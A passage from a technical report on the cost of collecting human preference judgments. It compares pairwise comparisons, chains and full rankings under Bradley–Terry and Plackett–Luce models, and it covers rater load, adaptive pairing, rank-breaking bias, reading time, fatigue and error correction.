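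Removing items reduces the number of raters needed in the same way. If the organiser can discard two of the ten responses before the study, chains of three need 98,728 raters, 57% fewer than with all ten. This can be easier than persuading people to answer longer queries.

Raising the degree makes small queries much more expensive, because each query covers a smaller fraction of the subsets. For ten responses and the same ε and δ, the numbers of raters are:

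| Degree ℓ | Ranking of five, load 7 | Ranking of ten, load 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,371 | 1,638 |
| 3 | 22,980 | 1,915 |
| 4 | 87,570 | 2,085 |
| 5 | 545,832 | 2,166 |

With ten items, a ranking of five covers ten of the 45 pairs but only one of the 252 sets of five. A ranking of all ten covers every subset, so statistics of a higher degree need only a few more samples, to allow for the larger number of shares being estimated. An organiser who doesn't yet know which statistics will matter therefore has a good reason to collect full rankings, if raters can manage them.

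All these numbers suffice for the guarantee, but nobody has proved that they are the smallest possible. Estimating a single share near 1/2 within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 385 raters, so the true minimum for degree 3 with full rankings of ten responses lies between about 385 and 1,915. A sharper value of T would reduce N and B by the same factor in every row of the main table. The choice between those queries would stay the same, although a given pool of raters might be able to use a smaller query.

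The steep growth with the number of items is harder to avoid. Halpern and colleagues model an organiser who wants to find the winner under a points system that requires sets of three, where each query gives exact results for one small set of candidates. If the size of the sets stays fixed as candidates are added, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows as the cube of the number of candidates, even if the organiser only needs to beat a random guess by a fixed margin. This result doesn't give a minimum for N, because it counts sets of candidates rather than raters and concerns finding a winner rather than every share. But it does show that the queries sometimes have to cover a large fraction of the triples, even without sampling error.

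## Recovering one shared ranking from noisy answers

So far, this report has considered the effort needed to describe a population whose members may disagree. That effort changes if the organiser instead assumes, as Condorcet did, that all raters share one correct order and that each answer is a noisy observation of it.

When raters share one ranking, each can make just one comparison because, with enough raters, the majority answers on all the pairs together give the correct order. Larger queries are therefore not necessary, and their benefit depends on how much they reduce the number of raters needed.

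When raters share one ranking, transitivity also works across raters. If one group finds that A beats B and another finds that B beats C, then A beats C, because a shared order cannot contain a loop. If each answer is independently right with probability 0.9, a single rater who sorts ten responses by merge-insertion gets the whole order right about 10% of the time. If the organiser instead gives each comparison to seven new raters, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. This recovers the full order with a probability of at least 94%, using at most 154 raters who each make one comparison.

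Recovering a shared ranking from noisy answers depends on the raters' errors being independent. If most raters mistake a longer response for a better one, asking more of them makes the organiser more confident in the wrong ranking. The method also returns a single order when people truly disagree, so its output doesn't show that the assumption of a shared ranking is false.

### How the total grows with the number of items

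An answer that is right with probability p carries

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 0.53 bits if p is 0.9, and 0.029 if p is 0.6. Picking out one of the 3,628,800 orders of ten responses takes 21.8 bits. For near-certainty, the organiser therefore needs at least about 41 comparisons in the first case and 750 in the second, however well they choose the pairs. When p is close to 1/2, halving its distance from 1/2 roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

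Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, credit Braverman and Mossel with the main result for raters whose error rate is the same on every pair, which is that a constant multiple of m log m comparisons is enough to estimate the order of m items accurately. The number of comparisons needed to sort without errors grows at the same rate.

The result requires the organiser to choose pairs based on earlier answers. With the same error rate on every pair, two neighbours in the order have the same chance of beating any third item, so only a direct comparison can show which ranks higher. An organiser who fixes the pairs in advance doesn't know which items are neighbours and must include every pair. For 100 items, that means 4,950 pairs, while merge-insertion uses at most 534.

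Under the Bradley–Terry model, indirect comparisons help. If A is slightly better than B, A also beats C slightly more often than B does. Negahban and colleagues built an algorithm called Rank Centrality on this fact. It simulates a walk that moves from item i to item j with a probability proportional to how often j beats i. If the walk spends time at each item in proportion to its strength, the flow from i to j is proportional to

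$$\gamma_i\cdot\frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j},$$

which is the same as the flow from j back to i. The walk therefore settles into these proportions, and the organiser can read the strengths from the time it spends at each item. According to Hajek and colleagues, Negahban's group proved that randomly chosen pairs are enough for accurate estimates, with a total of order m times a power of log m.

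Accurate estimates on average do not guarantee the exact order, which can take many more comparisons. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) considers the task of finding exactly which K items are best. The number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{m\log m}{\Delta_K^2},$$

where $\Delta_K$ is the gap in strength between the item in place K and the next one down. No method can improve on this order in the worst case. Recovering the full order means finding the best K items for every K, so the smallest gap between neighbours determines the total.

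That gap usually shrinks as the organiser adds items. If strengths are evenly spaced over a fixed range, going from 10 items to 20 reduces the gap from 1/9 of the range to 1/19, and the formula then gives nearly twelve times as many comparisons. Few organisers need to settle the order of two almost identical responses, and a target that allows such responses to swap places avoids most of the extra comparisons.

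### Which pairs to compare

*Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) also credits Negahban and colleagues with showing that the choice of pairs affects how many comparisons the organiser needs. In the extreme case, the items fall into two groups and no rater compares an item from one group with an item from the other. The organiser then learns nothing about how items in one group rank against items in the other, however many comparisons the raters make.

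Less extreme designs can also waste effort. Suppose an organiser has 900 comparisons to spend on ten responses of nearly equal quality. One plan places the responses in a line and asks for 100 answers on each of the nine neighbouring pairs. Another asks for 20 answers on each of the 45 pairs. These are the standard errors of the estimated differences in utility:

| Difference between | Nine pairs in a line | All 45 pairs |
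|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours in the line | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The two ends of the line | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Errors build up along the line, while comparing all pairs connects any two responses through many short chains of comparisons. By themselves, the 20 direct answers on a pair would give a standard error of 0.45, so most of the precision comes from indirect comparisons.

Hajek and colleagues use the spectral gap to measure how well a design connects the items. They draw the items as points and link any two that some rater has compared, with thicker links for more comparisons. The spectral gap is the second-smallest eigenvalue of this network's Laplacian matrix, and it is zero if the network falls into separate parts. For the two plans above, the gap is about 20 times larger with all 45 pairs than with the line. They also prove a limit on the error of a fitted Plackett–Luce model, which gets smaller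 as the gap grows.

They also show that random assignment is close to the best choice. If N raters rank k items each, then Nk must be at least of order m for reliable estimates, and order m log m is enough when each rater's items are random. The extra log m factor is there partly because random draws miss some items. If 100 raters each compare a random pair from 100 items, about 13 items never appear. As before, spreading the items evenly avoids this problem.

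### Winners and rankings under Plackett–Luce

In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) found that asking for the best of a large set barely helps in the worst case, compared with asking for the better of two items. In their setting, answers follow the Plackett–Luce model, the best item has strength 1, and the organiser chooses each set of k items after seeing the earlier answers. The goal is to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a ranking that reverses no pair whose strengths differ by ε or more.

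If each answer names only the winner, the number of queries is of order

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{m}{\delta},$$

whatever the value of k. If each answer instead gives the top r items in order, the number falls by a factor of r. They prove that no algorithm can improve on either order if it treats all items alike regardless of their labels. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found the same factor of r in the limit for a simpler task, finding one item that is nearly the best.

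These results describe how the number of queries grows, not how many raters to hire. For 100 items in sets of five, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one of the algorithms prescribes about 60 million winner queries. An organiser also needs the constants to compare formats in practice.

A limit derived by Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, provides them for items of nearly equal utility. If a rater gives the top r of k items in order, the answer contributes

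$$I=r-\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{k-i+1}$$

units of Fisher information, which measures how precisely answers determine the utilities. A pair has r = 1 and k = 2, so it contributes 1/2. The winner of five contributes 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A full ranking of five has r = 4, because the last place follows from the others, and contributes 4 − (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2), or about 2.72.

When the organiser spreads the sets evenly over m items, N queries give the difference between any two utilities a standard error of about

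$$\sqrt{\frac{2(m-1)}{N\,I}}.$$

For ten responses and a standard error of 0.1, N is 1,800 divided by I. This standard error corresponds to 2.5 percentage points in the chance that one response beats another.

| Query | Information I | Load λ | Queries N | Total comparisons B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.50 | 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Best of five, winner only | 0.80 | 4 | 2,250 | 9,000 |
| Best of five, every answer in the chain | 1.28 | 4 | 1,403 | 5,612 |
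| Ranking of five | 2.72 | 7 | 663 | 4,641 |
| Ranking of ten | 7.07 | 22 | 255 | 5,610 |

Asking a rater to pick only the best of five items takes four times the effort of comparing a pair and provides 1.6 times the information. Larger sets add little, because the information from picking the best of k items is 1 − 1/k, which is always less than twice the information from a pair. The rater reports only which item beat the rest, and any two particular items are seldom both in contention.

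The third row shows that much of the loss comes from discarding answers. If the rater finds the winner with a chain, the organiser can keep all four results. Under Plackett–Luce, the item that enters a chain in place j wins its first comparison with probability

$$\frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_j},$$

whichever of the earlier items it meets. The answers are independent of each other, and their information adds up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 1.28. This makes the chain 60% more informative for no extra effort.

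With a shared order, single pairs have both the lowest load and the lowest total. Larger rankings still reduce the number of raters, but they raise the total, whereas they reduced both when the target was every share of degree 3. An organiser who pays per comparison should use pairs, while one with only 700 raters could use rankings of five.

Giving each rater several pairs is another way to use a small pool. If everyone compares five pairs that together cover all ten responses, the load is 5, and 720 raters make 3,600 comparisons. Having each rater rank five responses instead takes 57 fewer raters but about 1,000 more comparisons. However, comparing five separate pairs requires a rater to read ten responses, twice as many as ranking five.

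Hajek and colleagues count the items shown to raters instead of comparisons, which favours large rankings. In simulations with 1,024 items, they kept the total number of items shown fixed and varied how many each rater ranked together. The squared error was about four times as large with pairs as with rankings of all 1,024 items when all items had equal utility, and about six times as large when utilities ranged from −2 to 2.

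The figures in the table also depend on how raters make errors. Plackett–Luce is equivalent to a model in which each rater misjudges each item once and then answers consistently. If raters instead make a fresh error in every comparison, each answer contributes 0.5 units regardless of the rater's other answers. Every format then needs about 3,600 comparisons in total, provided the organiser uses all the answers, so larger queries reduce the number of raters needed but not the total work.

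Research on finding the best K items, instead of the full order, has similar results. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) reports that Jang and colleagues (2017) proved the number of rankings required falls in proportion to 1/k. It finds that the number of winner-only answers required falls in proportion to 1 + 1/k, which soon levels off.

Winner-only queries can do much better when some items clearly stand out from the rest. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017), by Chen, Li and Mao, finds that the size of the set affects only one term in the number of queries. That term is the number of items divided by the set size, or roughly how many queries it takes to show every item once. It matters most when the items are easy to tell apart. If one of 100 responses is plainly the best, a rater who sees all 100 can pick it out in one query, whereas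 it takes 50 pairs just to show each response once. Saha and Gopalan's result describes the worst case, in which items are close and the organiser needs many repetitions anyway.

### Splitting rankings into pairs

Much ranking software accepts only pairwise comparisons, so organisers often split larger answers into the pairs they imply, which is known as rank breaking. A ranking of five items gives ten pairs, and a choice of the best of five gives four, each pairing the winner with one of the other items.

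Some ways of splitting answers give biased results even with unlimited data. Suppose three responses A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. The organiser asks some raters which response is best and others which is worst, then splits each answer into two pairs and calculates how often each response beats another.

| Result | True share | Pairs from "best" answers | Pairs from "worst" answers |
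|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| A beats C | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| B beats C | 67% | 67% | 69% |

The first question gives the right shares because, under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing one item over another as the best don't depend on which other items are present. This isn't true for choosing the worst. The model builds a ranking from the top, so whether an item comes last depends on all the choices before it.

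Khetan and Oh explain which pairs are safe, building on earlier results by Azari Soufiani and colleagues. The organiser looks for items that divide all the others into a group above and a group below. Each such item's wins over the items below it form a safe set of pairs, provided the organiser uses the whole set and gives its pairs equal weight. In a full ranking, every item except the last gives a safe set, so using all the pairs is safe. Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking is unsafe, and in the example it would reduce A's share against C from 75% to 69%.

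Pairs in different sets can have different weights. Khetan and Oh recommend a weight of 1/(k − p) for an item in place p of k, so that the winner's many comparisons don't dominate the fit. In rankings of five nearly equal items, equal weights preserve 92% of the information and these weights preserve 97%. The gain is small, and an organiser with complete rankings can avoid the loss by fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly.

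Rank breaking is more useful for incomplete answers. Suppose a rater identifies only the item in tenth place and says which items are above and below it. The exact probability of this answer is a sum over the 9! (362,880) possible orders of the items above. Rank breaking avoids this sum by splitting the answer into pairs, but Khetan and Oh estimate that it can make the squared error up to about p times larger for an item in place p, ignoring logarithmic factors.

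They also simulated rankings in which each rater saw 128 of 1,024 items and revealed which items were in eight random places. With safe pairs, the squared error shrank in proportion to the number of raters. An estimate from the same number of arbitrarily chosen pairs converged to wrong values. With few raters, though, this biased estimate sometimes had the smaller error because it varied less. Bias is therefore most harmful to an organiser with a large data set, who may see small standard errors and trust the result.

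The bias in a chain's raw comparisons, described earlier, also arises with a shared ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, the last of three equally good responses to enter a chain wins only a third of its comparisons, because it always faces the winner of the previous comparison. The chain formula above corrects this bias.

### Choosing pairs from earlier answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins, so it is greatest when the items have equal utility. When their utilities differ by 4, the better item wins 98% of the time, and the comparison provides about a fourteenth as much information as one between items of equal utility.

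The organiser can therefore use fewer comparisons by finding out which items are close and concentrating on those. If ten items have utilities that rise in steps of 1, comparing neighbours gives about three times as much information as comparing a random pair. With 100 such items, it gives about 26 times as much. But the organiser has to wait for some answers before choosing the next pairs.

The sort at the start of this section uses at most 154 raters, but it can take up to 22 rounds if the organiser waits for a majority on each comparison before asking the next. Some comparisons, such as the opening pairs, can go out together. Alternatively, the organiser can give each of the 45 pairs to five raters at once. This takes 225 raters and a single round, and it recovers the exact order slightly over 90% of the time. If a round takes a day, many organisers would rather pay for the extra 71 answers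 than wait.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways of choosing pairs. They simulated 100 items with normally distributed true values and raters whose answers were noisy and could include ties. The score for each method was the correlation between the estimated and true values. Three of the methods were:

- **Random pairing** draws pairs at random and fits a Bradley–Terry model.
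- **Borda–Copeland** compares all 4,950 pairs and scores each item by its wins.
- **Swiss InfoGain** works in rounds, like a Swiss chess tournament, and chooses pairs with a high estimated value of p(1 − p).

In the first experiment, most methods used about 550 comparisons, while Borda–Copeland used 4,950 and reached a correlation of about 0.96. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain achieved a higher correlation with only 550, and that it and the standard Swiss tournament were the only methods that consistently beat random pairing with so few comparisons.

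The second experiment varied the total number of comparisons from 500 to 20,000 and repeated each simulation with 100 random seeds. Swiss InfoGain stopped by itself after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Borda–Copeland needed more than 15,000 to clearly outperform it, and random pairing needed more than 17,500. At 20,000, random pairing caught up with Borda–Copeland.

The two experiments give different total comparisons for Swiss InfoGain, about 550 and up to 2,500. If the second figure is right, the saving over one complete set of pairs is closer to half than to eight ninths. The noise level is also unclear, because the paper's formula gives an item with a 400-point advantage a 73% chance of winning, while the text gives about 90%. The pseudocode fits the Bradley–Terry model in only 20 small steps, which may have worsened random pairing's results at low totals. The results support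 choosing pairs adaptively when comparisons are scarce, but the advantage could be much larger or smaller with real raters.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos point out that random pairing lets the organiser prepare every pair in advance, while the Swiss methods need several rounds. If each item appears once per round, 550 comparisons take 11 rounds and 2,500 take 50. They also tried a compromise that used random pairs for the first half of the comparisons and a Swiss tournament for the rest. This shortens the wait, but at about 550 comparisons it did worse than random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit.

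Adaptive pairing also makes raw win counts misleading, because items that do well go on to face stronger opponents. An item with six wins against the leaders may be better than one with eight wins against weaker items. The organiser has to fit a model or use ratings that account for the strength of each item's opponents.

The same idea works for larger queries. *Beyond Labels* tested it on a different task, teaching a program to classify words as positive or negative, with simulated raters based on human data. The program chose the most informative words at each step. Reaching 75% accuracy took 1,310 queries when raters labelled one word at a time and 468 when they picked the most positive or most negative of four words and labelled it. It took 191 when they ranked four words and marked where the positive ones ended. Each choice also came with a label, so this isn't a direct test of Saha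 and Gopalan's result for winners.

Saha and Gopalan propose an algorithm called Beat-the-Pivot for ranking many items from judgments of small sets. It first finds an item that is close to the best, which becomes the pivot. It then divides the other items into small groups, adds the pivot to each, and has raters judge every group many times. The algorithm ranks the items by how often each wins relative to the pivot, which puts items from different groups on a common scale even though raters never compare them directly.

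With 100 items in sets of five, the first stage takes 25 rounds. In each round, the current leader is compared with four new items and replaced if one of them does clearly better, much as in a chain. The second stage has 25 groups, all judged in one round. The total is 26 rounds however many raters judge each set, because all the raters in a round can work at the same time.

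## How hard the queries are for people

The load λ counts every comparison as equally hard, whether it is a rater's first or twentieth and whether the items are pictures or pages of text. The satisfaction ratings in the SeqRank study are a reason to doubt this.

Researchers usually measure effort by timing people or asking them how hard the task was. Both measures can mislead. *Simple Surveys* (2019) used answer times as a rough proxy for cognitive load, but the respondents were paid workers who could move on to other paid tasks after answering 80 questions. A short answer time could therefore mean that the question was easy or that the worker rushed.

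Many researchers collect self-reports with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed in 1988. As *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) explains, people rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration from 0 to 100, and the final score is a weighted average of these ratings. The score describes a whole task, so it can't show which comparison was hard.

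### Where effort departs from the number of comparisons

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, timed several answer formats. They asked 21 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to choose magazine covers from AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein and Barack Obama. Each task called for a particular balance between realism and vivid colour. Workers used a different format for each task and kept answering until they found a suitable picture.

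| Format | Mean time per answer | Standard deviation | Mental effort, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2.8 s | 1.4 s | 2.75 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 s | 12.3 s | 2.25 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 s | 14.0 s | 3.00 |

Workers took 45% longer to produce a partial ranking than a full one, even though a partial ranking puts only some of the pictures in order and so should take no more comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest that workers needed the extra time to decide which pictures to rank, a step not included in λ.

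Full rankings also got the lowest score for mental effort, although each took four times as long as a pair. Workers scored each format after using it repeatedly, so the scores may reflect the number of rounds as well as the difficulty of each answer. The gap between pairs and full rankings could also be due to chance, because the study was small and its significance tests compared each of these formats only with a new one that Chen and colleagues had designed.

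More items do not always lead people to report more effort either. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think* (2025) describes an experiment with quadratic surveys, in which people divide a fixed number of credits among options and casting v votes for one option uses v² credits. Of the 40 participants, half voted on 6 public priorities, such as education and healthcare, and half on 24. Within each half, ten people used a plain page and ten sorted the options into categories before voting.

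| | 6 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page: mean NASA-TLX score | 43.2 | 34.6 |
| Plain page: mean time | 2.3 min | 7.5 min |
| Sorting first: mean NASA-TLX score | 35.4 | 42.0 |
| Sorting first: mean time | 3.0 min | 11.9 min |

On the plain page, people with 24 options took over three times as long as those with 6 but reported a lower workload. None of the differences in workload is statistically reliable, because each group had ten people and scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 18. The lower scores may also reflect less effort. In interviews, 11 of the 20 people who used the plain page described settling for an answer that was good enough, compared with 3 of the 20 who sorted first. A low workload score therefore doesn't show that a format produces careful answers.

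### Faster comparisons in longer lists

Longer lists can also make each comparison quicker. In *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) studied 308 people who ranked ideas for reforming Finland's off-road traffic law. Participants ranked small random groups of ideas from 41 topics, each with 2 to 15 ideas. The time per pair, calculated by dividing the time for each ranking by the number of pairs it put in order, fell as the lists grew. The researchers estimate that using longer lists could cut total evaluation time by up to two thirds.

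Part of the time saved comes from transitivity. Ranking five ideas takes seven comparisons but orders ten pairs, so the time per pair would fall by 30% even if every comparison took equally long. With 15 ideas, the most in any topic, 42 comparisons order 105 pairs, which would cut the time per pair by 60%. The saving of two thirds is larger still, so people either made each comparison faster or skipped some that a careful sort requires. Lee and colleagues do not report whether longer lists contained more mistakes.

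*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured mistakes in a test where ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work trained a simulated hopping robot. They spent 21 minutes with each of two tools. One showed pairs of videos. The other let them select two groups of videos and say which group was better, then turned the answer into labelled pairs, with each video appearing at least once.

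In the same amount of time, participants produced 86.7% more labels with groups than with pairs. Judged against the robot's true reward, 10.8% of the labels from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% from pairs, so the group tool produced about 1.9 times as many correct labels. But participants rated pairs as easier to use, and one who did well with both tools called the group tool more cognitively demanding.

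More labels do not necessarily mean more information, because if one group is clearly better than the other, all the pairs drawn from them are easy to judge. In a simulation where each method got the same number of labels, comparing groups that the software chose produced worse robots than comparing pairs. In the human test, the average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but Kompatscher and colleagues note that ten participants are too few for a statistically significant result.

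### Reading and deciding

A rater has to read the items before comparing them, and the number of comparisons does not measure this work. In a ranking of ten responses, each response takes part in about four comparisons on average, but a rater who remembers it has to read it only once. If reading an item takes r seconds and each decision takes d seconds, a query with k items and c comparisons takes

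$$t=rk+dc.$$

The table uses two made-up examples. For pictures, r and d are both 1 second, which gives 3 seconds for a pair, close to the 2.8 that Chen and colleagues measured. For long responses, reading takes 60 seconds and each decision takes 10.

| Query | Items read | Comparisons | Pictures | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 3 s | 130 s |
| Chain of three | 3 | 2 | 5 s | 200 s |
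| Best two of four | 4 | 4 | 8 s | 280 s |
| Ranking of five | 5 | 7 | 12 s | 370 s |
| Ranking of ten | 10 | 22 | 32 s | 820 s |

Ranking ten items takes 22 times as many comparisons as ranking two, but in these examples it takes only about 11 times as much time for pictures and 6 times as much for long responses.

These times assume perfect memory. If raters reread both responses before every decision, each comparison takes 130 seconds, and ranking ten responses takes 48 minutes instead of 14. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, because they may remember that a response contained a factual error without remembering its tone.

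Because reading takes time, it is also efficient to ask one more question about items that a rater has already read. In a best–worst choice, the rater picks both the best and the worst item of a set. With four responses, this takes four comparisons: two opening pairs, one between the winners and one between the losers. This settles the order of five of the six pairs, while picking only the best settles three. Asking for the worst item as well raises the load by a third, from three comparisons to four, but raises the time in the example only from 270 seconds to 280.

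A best–worst choice among four items never shows which of the two middle items a rater prefers, and which items are in the middle depends on the rater. Counting the five known pairs would therefore bias estimates of population shares in the same way as counting every answer in a chain. Asking for the best two of four, in order, takes the same four comparisons and reveals the rater's favourite in every triple, whereas a best–worst choice reveals it in only three of the four triples. None of the studies above timed best–worst choices, so the saving in the example is still a prediction.

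### When a ranking saves time

For shares of degree ℓ, a ranking of k items does the work of $\binom{k}{\ell}$ separate chains of ℓ items. It therefore saves total rater time if

$$t_{\text{ranking}}<\binom{k}{\ell}\,t_{\text{chain}}.$$

These are the break-even factors, which give the number of times longer a ranking can take before the saving disappears:

| Ranking | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
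|---|---|---|---|
| Four items | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Five items | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Six items | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Ten items | 45 | 120 | 210 |

For degree 2, the chain is a single pair, and the rule depends on whether a ranking takes less time per pair than separate comparisons do. Lee and colleagues measured this, so their results show a saving for pairwise shares.

For degree 3, a ranking of five has to take less than ten times as long as a chain of three to be more efficient. The ratio is 2.4 in the picture example and 1.85 for long responses. If raters reread everything, it is 3.5. A rater who ignored transitivity and compared all ten pairs would make five times as many comparisons as in the chain, half the break-even factor.

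The times from the magazine study support the same conclusion. A chain of three pictures takes at least as long as one pair (2.8 seconds) and should take no longer than two pairs (5.6 seconds). The full rankings therefore took about two to four times as long as a chain would have. At that ratio, rankings save time for lists of five or more pictures, and probably for lists of four.

Longer rankings save a lot of rater time when the organiser needs every triple among ten long responses. In the example, chains of three take about 12,800 hours, rankings of five take 2,360 and rankings of ten take 436. If raters reread everything, these totals rise to about 16,600, 5,810 and 1,520 hours, but longer rankings still take less time.

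If all raters share one order, memory matters more. The earlier comparison for that case found that single pairs needed the fewest comparisons under the Plackett–Luce model. These are the hours needed for the same precision with long responses:

| Query | Number of queries | Read once | Reread every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 3,600 | 130 h | 130 h |
| Ranking of five | 663 | 68 h | 168 h |
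| Ranking of ten | 255 | 58 h | 203 h |

Ranking takes about half as long as comparing pairs if raters remember what they read, but longer if they don't. An organiser who pays by the hour therefore can't choose between the formats by counting comparisons.

Training takes a fixed amount of time and money per rater, which favours rankings because they need fewer raters. Chen and colleagues paid workers $5.50 to pass a screening quiz and $19 for the main task. If each rater first needs five minutes of instructions, a ranking of five long responses takes 1.34 times as long as a chain of three, compared with 1.85 times without the instructions.

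### Fatigue and practice

Long sessions may tire raters, but the evidence is thin. *Composite Diffusion* (2023) describes a preliminary survey in which 14 people, aged 20 to 80, answered 75 rating questions about computer-generated pictures. Many said the survey's length made it tough, and the researchers attributed some fatigue to the cognitive load. These reports don't establish whether people's later answers were worse.

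Practice can have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues had workers complete four tasks in a row with the new format. By the last task, they stopped sooner after a good picture appeared than people using any other format. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence, but warn that fatigue could also affect the measure, since tired people stop early too.

The load λ is a poor guide to how tiring a session will be. A rater who judges 22 separate pairs of long responses reads 44 responses in 48 minutes, while one who ranks ten responses makes the same number of comparisons but reads only ten. Breaks may also help. In the robot study, participants worked in three-minute rounds, with about two minutes between rounds while the software retrained its models.

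An organiser can check for fatigue by shuffling the queries and comparing error rates early and late in the session. This works for pairs and short rankings but is harder within one long sort, because each question depends on the previous answers and the last comparisons may be between closer items than the first.

### Accuracy with four items and five

In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected rankings that have a correct answer. They asked 1,152 Mechanical Turk workers to order countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Of these, 720 saw sets of four items and 432 saw sets of five. Many also predicted how other people would answer.

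The table shows how well the combined answers matched the truth when workers ranked every item and predicted the full ranking. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if none is. The figures are averages over three voting rules.

| Items | Votes only, sets of four | Votes only, sets of five | With predictions, sets of four | With predictions, sets of five |
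|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Films | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Paintings | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that larger sets bring the result closer to the truth because voters provide more information. This holds when the predictions are included, but with votes alone, accuracy fell for countries and films as the sets grew and rose only for paintings.

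Neither pattern shows the effect of set size alone. Different workers answered the two versions, and those with sets of five answered 12 questions instead of 10. The sets of four came from the top 50 items in each category and the sets of five from the top 36. A clean test would give the same workers sets of both sizes, drawn from the same items.

### How random errors change the frontier

The frontier between load and number of queries assumed that raters never make mistakes. Suppose instead that each sample names the wrong favourite among three items with probability e, and that the wrong answers are split evenly between the other two. If an item's true share is p, the share that the organiser observes approaches

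$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)\frac{e}{2}.$$

With e at 10%, a true share of 60% appears as 56%. Adding raters makes the 56% estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 60%.

An organiser who knows e can undo the distortion with

$$p=\frac{q-e/2}{1-3e/2}.$$

This also magnifies the sampling error, so the number of raters has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-3e/2)^2$. An organiser who ignores the errors has to allow for them within the margin of error ε. The distortion is largest when everyone has the same favourite, since its share of 1 then appears as 1 − e. That leaves only ε − e for sampling error, so the number of raters grows by a factor of $(\varepsilon/(\varepsilon-e))^2$. If e is as large as ε, no number of raters gives the guarantee.

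Here is what happens with ten responses and a margin of 0.05 if errors increase with load. The error rates are invented.

| Query | Error rate e | Raters without errors | Raters if errors are corrected | Raters if errors are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 1% | 229,800 | 236,900 | 359,100 |
| Ranking of five | 2% | 22,980 | 24,400 | 63,800 |
| Ranking of ten | 4% | 1,915 | 2,170 | 47,900 |

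With the correction, full rankings still require the least work by a wide margin. Without it, they still need the fewest raters but take about 1,053,000 comparisons in total, more than the 718,000 for chains. Rankings of five take the fewest, at 447,000. If the error rate rises with load, the best choice can therefore shift from the longest query to one of medium length.

The correction still works at much higher error rates. If chains gave the wrong favourite 10% of the time and rankings of five did so 30% of the time, rankings would still need fewer comparisons in total.

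The organiser has to estimate the error rate e for each format, for instance with questions that have known answers. Repeating a question also works, although raters who remember their first answer will seem more reliable than they are. A single error rate is a simplification, because people make more mistakes when items are close. The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models allow for this, but only by assuming that raters share one order.

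### Errors that more raters cannot remove

Some errors favour items because of where they appear. One participant in the quadratic survey said they would probably have given medical research many more votes if it had been the first option they saw. In a ranking, a rater who wants to finish can leave items in their original order.

For pairs, the organiser can measure this bias and remove it by using both orders. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, but 20% of raters choose whatever comes first. A then wins 76% of comparisons when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. Using both orders equally often gives an average of 66%, the same as if raters made random errors 10% of the time. The gap between the two orders equals the 20% of raters who choose whatever comes first, and correcting for it recovers the true 70%. An organiser who always shows A first would see only the 76% and couldn't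 make this correction.

Earlier answers can influence later ones too. When participants in the Finnish study gave an idea one star out of five, their next rating was one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. After a five-star rating, the figures were 22% and 39%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as bias from the previous rating, but some of the pattern could come from differences between people, since a harsh rater gives many low ratings in a row. Comparisons avoid the problem of differing harshness because even a harsh rater has to choose one of the items.

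Other errors favour an item wherever it appears. In the *Composite Diffusion* survey, some people gave beautiful pictures higher ratings for unrelated qualities. Shuffling the pictures does not remove this error, and if most raters make it, neither does a larger sample. In *SP-Rank*, for example, the combined votes on sets of four paintings put slightly more than half of the pairs in the wrong order.

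Predictions of how others will vote can correct a shared mistake if some raters know better. Suppose most people wrongly believe that a famous painting sold for more than an obscure one. They predict that most people will choose the famous painting, and so do the few who know the truth, because they expect to be outnumbered. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which here is the obscure painting. For the paintings in sets of four, adding predictions raised Kendall's tau from −0.10 to 0.56.

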